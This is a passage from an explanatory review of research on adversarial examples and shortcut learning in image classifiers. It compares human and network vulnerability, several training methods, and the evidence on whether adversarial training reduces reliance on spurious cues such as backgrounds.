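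Every attack on people in these experiments was made using a network, so an attack's failure is weak evidence that people have no comparable weaknesses. Networks can also look robust to attacks made using other networks. In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks seldom transferred between networks that arranged their features differently. If human vision has flaws of its own, attacks made for other systems would probably miss them.

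Gaziv and colleagues altered most of people's answers with changes of size 30 or less made using an adversarially trained network, although changes made using an ordinary network had suggested that people's answers were stable within that limit. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because a better model of human vision might reveal smaller changes that work. Even their best model did not match people exactly, since people needed changes about twice as large as a second network trained in the same way did. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes the wider evidence on whether adversarial training makes networks more like people as mixed, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that robustness is not enough to make networks categorize as people do.

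A fairer comparison is between people and a network that faces the same attack, built for a different network. In the tests by Veerabadran and colleagues, that network still gave the answer the attack was designed to produce far more often than people did. People therefore resist these attacks better, but the comparison doesn't test attacks that somebody could build for people if they had the gradient for human vision.

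There are also reasons to expect people to be harder to attack. Zhou and Firestone point out that slightly rotating or rescaling an image often undoes a faint perturbation. People constantly move their eyes and heads, which might have a similar effect. The eye also can't detect some changes. In the picture of a panda that a network takes for a gibbon, the perturbation is smaller than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. If people resist it, that may be due to the limits of eyes and screens, and may be weak evidence of how people categorise what they see.

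Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight can't be the main explanation. The same method produced some patterns that people could interpret and others that they could not, and networks also fail when an object changes colour or appears in an unusual pose, differences that anyone can see. These are good reasons to think that people and networks categorise some images differently, but they don't show whether human vision has small-scale weaknesses of its own. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, that makes mistakes on noisy or naturally varying images must also have adversarial examples. The argument doesn't show whether people's adversarial examples are the same as those of networks.

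Some researchers are now trying to build better substitutes for the missing gradient. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* trained networks on people's answers to ambiguous pictures. Training on the whole group's answers raised the networks' prediction accuracy by about 4%, and further training on one person's answers added about 2%. The researchers then used these networks to make pictures meant to push particular people towards different answers.

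*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) attacks networks that predict brain activity rather than people's answers. The networks model areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. A pilot test suggested that the changes were too small for people to notice. The attacks can follow a gradient because they target a model of the brain. The effect of such changes on real brain responses is unknown, according to the paper.

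## Does changing which cues a network uses make it robust?

If shortcut learning and adversarial fragility have the same cause, a change in training that reduces one should also reduce the other. Researchers have tried many such changes, but most have measured only one of the two effects. They also use "robust" in different senses. A network can be robust to random damage such as blur and noise, to data in which a shortcut no longer works, or to an attacker who searches for the most harmful small change to the input.

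### Training on repainted photographs

After finding that networks preferred texture to shape, Geirhos and colleagues tried to train the preference away. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that an animal's fur no longer helped to identify it. To check that texture had become nearly useless, they used the repainted pictures to train the BagNet that uses only squares of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the right label for 10.0% of the pictures, down from 70.0% for ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79.0% on the same measure.

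In the cue-conflict test, this ResNet-50 followed shape in 81% of its decisions, up from 22%. It also handled almost every distortion tested better, except blur. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of picture raised it to 74.6%. This joint training also lowered the error score from 76.7 to 69.3 on ImageNet-C, which tests 15 kinds of damage such as noise, fog and pixelation. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the robustness to the preference for shape, since noise or snow disturbs an object's texture more than its outline.

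Repainting also exposes a network to a much wider variety of images, which could explain the gain equally well. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations. They trained ResNet18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes with edge drawings, which keep an object's outlines and remove its texture. They repainted some of these drawings and blended others with photographs. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs and scored about 87% on them. The table shows how many of 100 conflict images each network labelled by shape or by texture, and its accuracy on damaged pictures.

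| Extra training pictures | Shape | Texture | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings made a network choose shape more often than training on repainted photographs did, but the network trained on edge drawings handled damaged pictures slightly worse than the one with no extra training. The network that did best on damaged pictures chose shape only 22 times. Across the six networks, the correlation between shape choices and accuracy on damaged pictures was about −0.04. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improved robustness and that the preference for shape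 was a by-product. The comparison was not perfectly even, because in the last stage of training edge drawings had only a hundredth of the weight of ordinary photographs, while repainted photographs had full weight.

In another experiment, the researchers adjusted only the settings with which an ordinary network rescales its internal values. Adjusting these on blurred pictures raised accuracy on such pictures from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on repainted photographs raised the number of shape choices from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network must already have learned shape cues and cues that survive blur, but given them little weight. Retraining only the last layer had pointed to the same conclusion about spurious correlations. The result helps explain the network's weakness but doesn't fix it, because the network was adjusted on the same kind of altered pictures it was tested on.

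Both teams tested distorted images rather than deliberate attacks, so their results are evidence on whether relying on shape helps a network recognize damaged images, but they don't show whether it makes the network harder to fool deliberately.

### Classifiers that model the whole input

Another way to discourage shortcuts is to change what the network has to learn. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns how likely the picture would be if a given label were right, p(x | y), and chooses the label y with the largest

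p(x | y) × p(y),

where p(y) is how common the label is.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from diffusion models. To classify a photograph of a bird, they add noise to it and have the model remove the noise, once given the label "landbird" and once given "waterbird". They then choose the label that gives the smaller error. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once the background gives the right answer, but a generative classifier has to model the bird as well.

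They compared the two approaches on five standard tests. In four of them, the score after the shift is accuracy on the group of examples the network classifies least accurately, such as landbirds pictured over water. In the fifth, which uses tissue slides, it is accuracy on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data.

| Test | Ordinary, familiar data | Ordinary, after the shift | Generative, familiar data | Generative, after the shift |
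|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds and waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better after the shift in every test, but on comments they scored nearly 11 percentage points lower on familiar data. Size probably doesn't explain the gains. The generative image model had about 15 times as many weights as a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on the birds, and the generative model for comments was smaller than the model it was compared with.

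Li and colleagues also measured how much each model was still learning during training. On comments where the shortcut gave the right answer, the ordinary model's training signal quickly fell to nearly zero, while the generative model's did not. Shah and colleagues had attributed simplicity bias to the same loss of training signal.

Their tests on artificial data make the result less convincing as evidence that using many cues helps. Each example had one reliable cue, one spurious cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise values. After 16 training examples, a simple generative classifier gave the spurious cue almost no weight, whereas an ordinary linear classifier needed thousands of examples to reduce its reliance on that cue. The generative classifier modelled every cue but based its decisions mostly on the most consistent one. When the researchers made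 the reliable cue four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data.

If the few-cues account is right, these classifiers should also resist attacks better. Li and colleagues mention other work in which generative classifiers did so, but their own comparison covers only natural shifts.

### Human similarity judgements and marked regions

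A third approach uses people's judgements directly. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. They adjusted a large vision model until it chose the same picture as people 61.7% of the time, close to the maximum possible of 66.7%, which is limited by how often people disagree with each other. They then used this model to label huge numbers of ImageNet triplets and trained other vision models to reproduce those labels.

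The training changed which pictures the models treated as alike. Before this training, one model placed lizards near plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. Every model also became more accurate on tests where the training and test pictures came from different subtypes of each class. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

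ImageNet-A is a collection of "natural adversarial examples", which are ordinary, unaltered photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier. The gains are therefore in handling natural variation, and the main results include no deliberate attacks. Some of the improvement may also come from learning from a large, capable model rather than from the human judgements that shaped that model.

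In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) use a technique from adversarial training to remove shortcuts. Someone first marks the parts of each training picture that should not matter, such as the area around a skin lesion. An earlier method penalised the network whenever its output was sensitive to the marked pixels. But that sensitivity can change sharply after a tiny alteration to the picture, so a network can avoid the penalty on the training picture and still use the shortcut on a slightly different one. The new method looks for the alteration to the marked area that makes the network most sensitive to that area, and penalises the sensitivity on the altered picture.

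On skin-lesion photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 51.7% with standard training to 78.2% with the best version of the method. On plant photographs, it rose from 52.5% to 82.3%. Ghitu and colleagues report accuracy on different groups of pictures but not under adversarial attack. There is little reason to expect the method to protect against an attacker who can change any pixel, because the penalty applies only to the marked area. A network trained this way could ignore bandages and rulers and still change its answer after a faint alteration to the lesion.

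### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

If the few-cues account is right, then conversely, training a network to resist attacks should make it rely less on shortcuts. Earlier results cast doubt on this. The adversarially trained networks of Shah and colleagues still ignored the vehicles beside the digits, and the one that Carter and colleagues studied still made confident predictions from scattered pixels. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can even increase reliance on shortcuts.

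Their argument starts with a weighted sum that predicts a number. Some cues, which they call core, determine the right answer, while spurious cues merely tend to accompany the core ones. For normally distributed data, they prove that the average squared error under attack is

(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) × σ + ε × k)²,

where σ is the typical error on unaltered data and ε is the attacker's budget. The value k measures the size of the weights. For an L2 budget, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an L-infinity budget, it is the sum of their absolute values.

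Suppose one predictor gives a core cue a weight of 1 and has a typical error of 0.1. Another gives the core cue and the background a weight of 0.5 each, and has a typical error of 0.2 because the background doesn't always match. For an L2 attack, k is the length of the weight vector, which is 1 for the first predictor and about 0.71 for the second. With an attack budget of 0.5, the squared error under attack is about 0.34 for the first and 0.28 for the second. Ordinary training would favor the first predictor, since it is more accurate on unaltered data, but adversarial training would favor the second, because an attacker has to spread the same budget over two cues.

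With an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change both cues by the full amount, so k is 1 for both predictors and adding the background doesn't help. If the background's values are three times as large as the core cue's, however, the background needs only a third of the weight, and k falls to about 0.67. Adversarial training of this kind should therefore encourage reliance on a spurious cue only when its values are larger than the core cue's.

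Moayeri and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 adversarially trained networks, ten with L2 budgets and ten with L-infinity budgets, and compared them with ordinary networks of the same two designs. One test placed objects on new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from random pictures. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a network relies on the background. This drop was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the L2 networks and five of the L-infinity networks. One ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

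A test on landbirds and waterbirds gave a similar result. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks had a larger performance gap than ordinary networks between birds on their usual background and birds on the wrong one. The evidence is strong for L2 training, but five or six networks out of ten is weak evidence that L-infinity training has a general effect.

Robustness also depends on how the test images differ from the training images. Adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on clean photographs, and their accuracy on blurred or noisy versions was lower by roughly the same proportion. The proportional loss was larger on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes. ObjectNet changes the familiar backgrounds that blur leaves in place, but it also shows objects from unusual angles, so backgrounds may not explain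 the whole loss.

In a final experiment, the team added a shortcut by slightly raising the red values in most pictures from five CIFAR-10 classes and the green values in most pictures from the other five. The more reliably the tint indicated which group of classes a picture came from, the more accurate the trained network was under attack, as long as the test pictures kept the tint. The difference in accuracy between the most and least reliable tints was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures.

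In this experiment, a shortcut made a network harder to fool, which contradicts the simple claim that shortcuts make networks fragile. Moayeri and colleagues call the experiment contrived and accept that the spurious cues that help against attacks may differ from those other researchers blame for fragility. A tint also adds a cue without removing any, so the result fits the arithmetic in which sufficiently strong extra cues widen the margin.

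### Robust accuracy and the limits of the test

The best ordinary networks classify nearly 100% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but almost none after an attack that can change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial training has narrowed this gap without closing it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported a network that scored 93.7% on unaltered pictures and 73.7% under a standard set of four attacks. The second score was a record at the time, up from 71.1%. The gain took about 500 million training pictures, most of them synthetic, even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and its images are 32 by 32 pixels.

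Later networks may have passed that record, but high robust accuracy is still far from routine. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the 2026 paper *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* scored 61.6% with the same budget, though against a different attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more computing power could take the existing methods. They trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula for the error under attack:

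error = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards 0, but E remains. In a fuller version, B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90% even with perfectly realistic pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The prediction extrapolates about a billionfold beyond the record network, so the exact level of the plateau is uncertain.

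To find out why perfect accuracy seemed impossible, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network got wrong. They averaged about 64% accuracy, some 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If people classified all the other altered pictures correctly, they would score about 90% on the whole test. GPT-4 classified 44% of the same 2,629 pictures correctly.

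The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning the attack had left no recognisable object of the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had created a fairly clear picture of something else. The table shows the effect of removing the invalid pictures.

| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
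| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| People, assuming no errors on pictures the network got right | 90.5% | 96.5% |

Removing the invalid pictures was bound to improve the human score, since the team used people's mistakes to decide which pictures were invalid. The two rows also measure different things, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, while people saw only the results of that search. The 90.5% is therefore not people's robust accuracy, and its closeness to the predicted plateau could be a coincidence. It is also a rough estimate, since it comes from only three viewers, all researchers on the project.

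Even so, some of the network's apparent failures are faults in the test. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a deer to people, a network that reasonably answers "deer" is marked wrong. The altered animal pictures used by Gaziv and colleagues had the same problem. But the record network still got about one picture in five wrong after the invalid ones were removed.

### Faint cues and unreliable cues

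These deceptive pictures suggest that adversarial training changes which cues a network uses. To fool an adversarially trained network, an attacker more often has to make changes that people can see and interpret. Yet this kind of training can also make a network more dependent on backgrounds. Both results make sense if adversarial training favors cues that an attacker would have to change a lot, whether or not those cues still predict the label in other settings.

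A lake behind a bird is large and hard to erase, so nothing in adversarial training discourages a network from using it, even though it is a poor cue for identifying birds photographed elsewhere. A fragment of whisker is reliable but easy to erase. A method that targets shortcuts would keep the whisker and drop the lake, while one that targets fragility might do the reverse. The two goals coincide only for cues that are both faint and unreliable, such as a trace left by a particular camera.

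Shortcut learning and adversarial fragility can therefore change independently, and L2 adversarial training often reduces one while worsening the other. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* found a similar conflict in CLIP models between resisting direct attacks and coping with distribution shift. The evidence on whether changing a network's cues makes it less fragile is less complete. Methods using repainted photographs, generative classifiers, human similarity judgements and marked regions all improved performance on damaged or unfamiliar pictures, but the studies did not report whether the same networks became harder to attack. These results support the claim that networks often use the wrong cues, but they do not test the claim about fragility.
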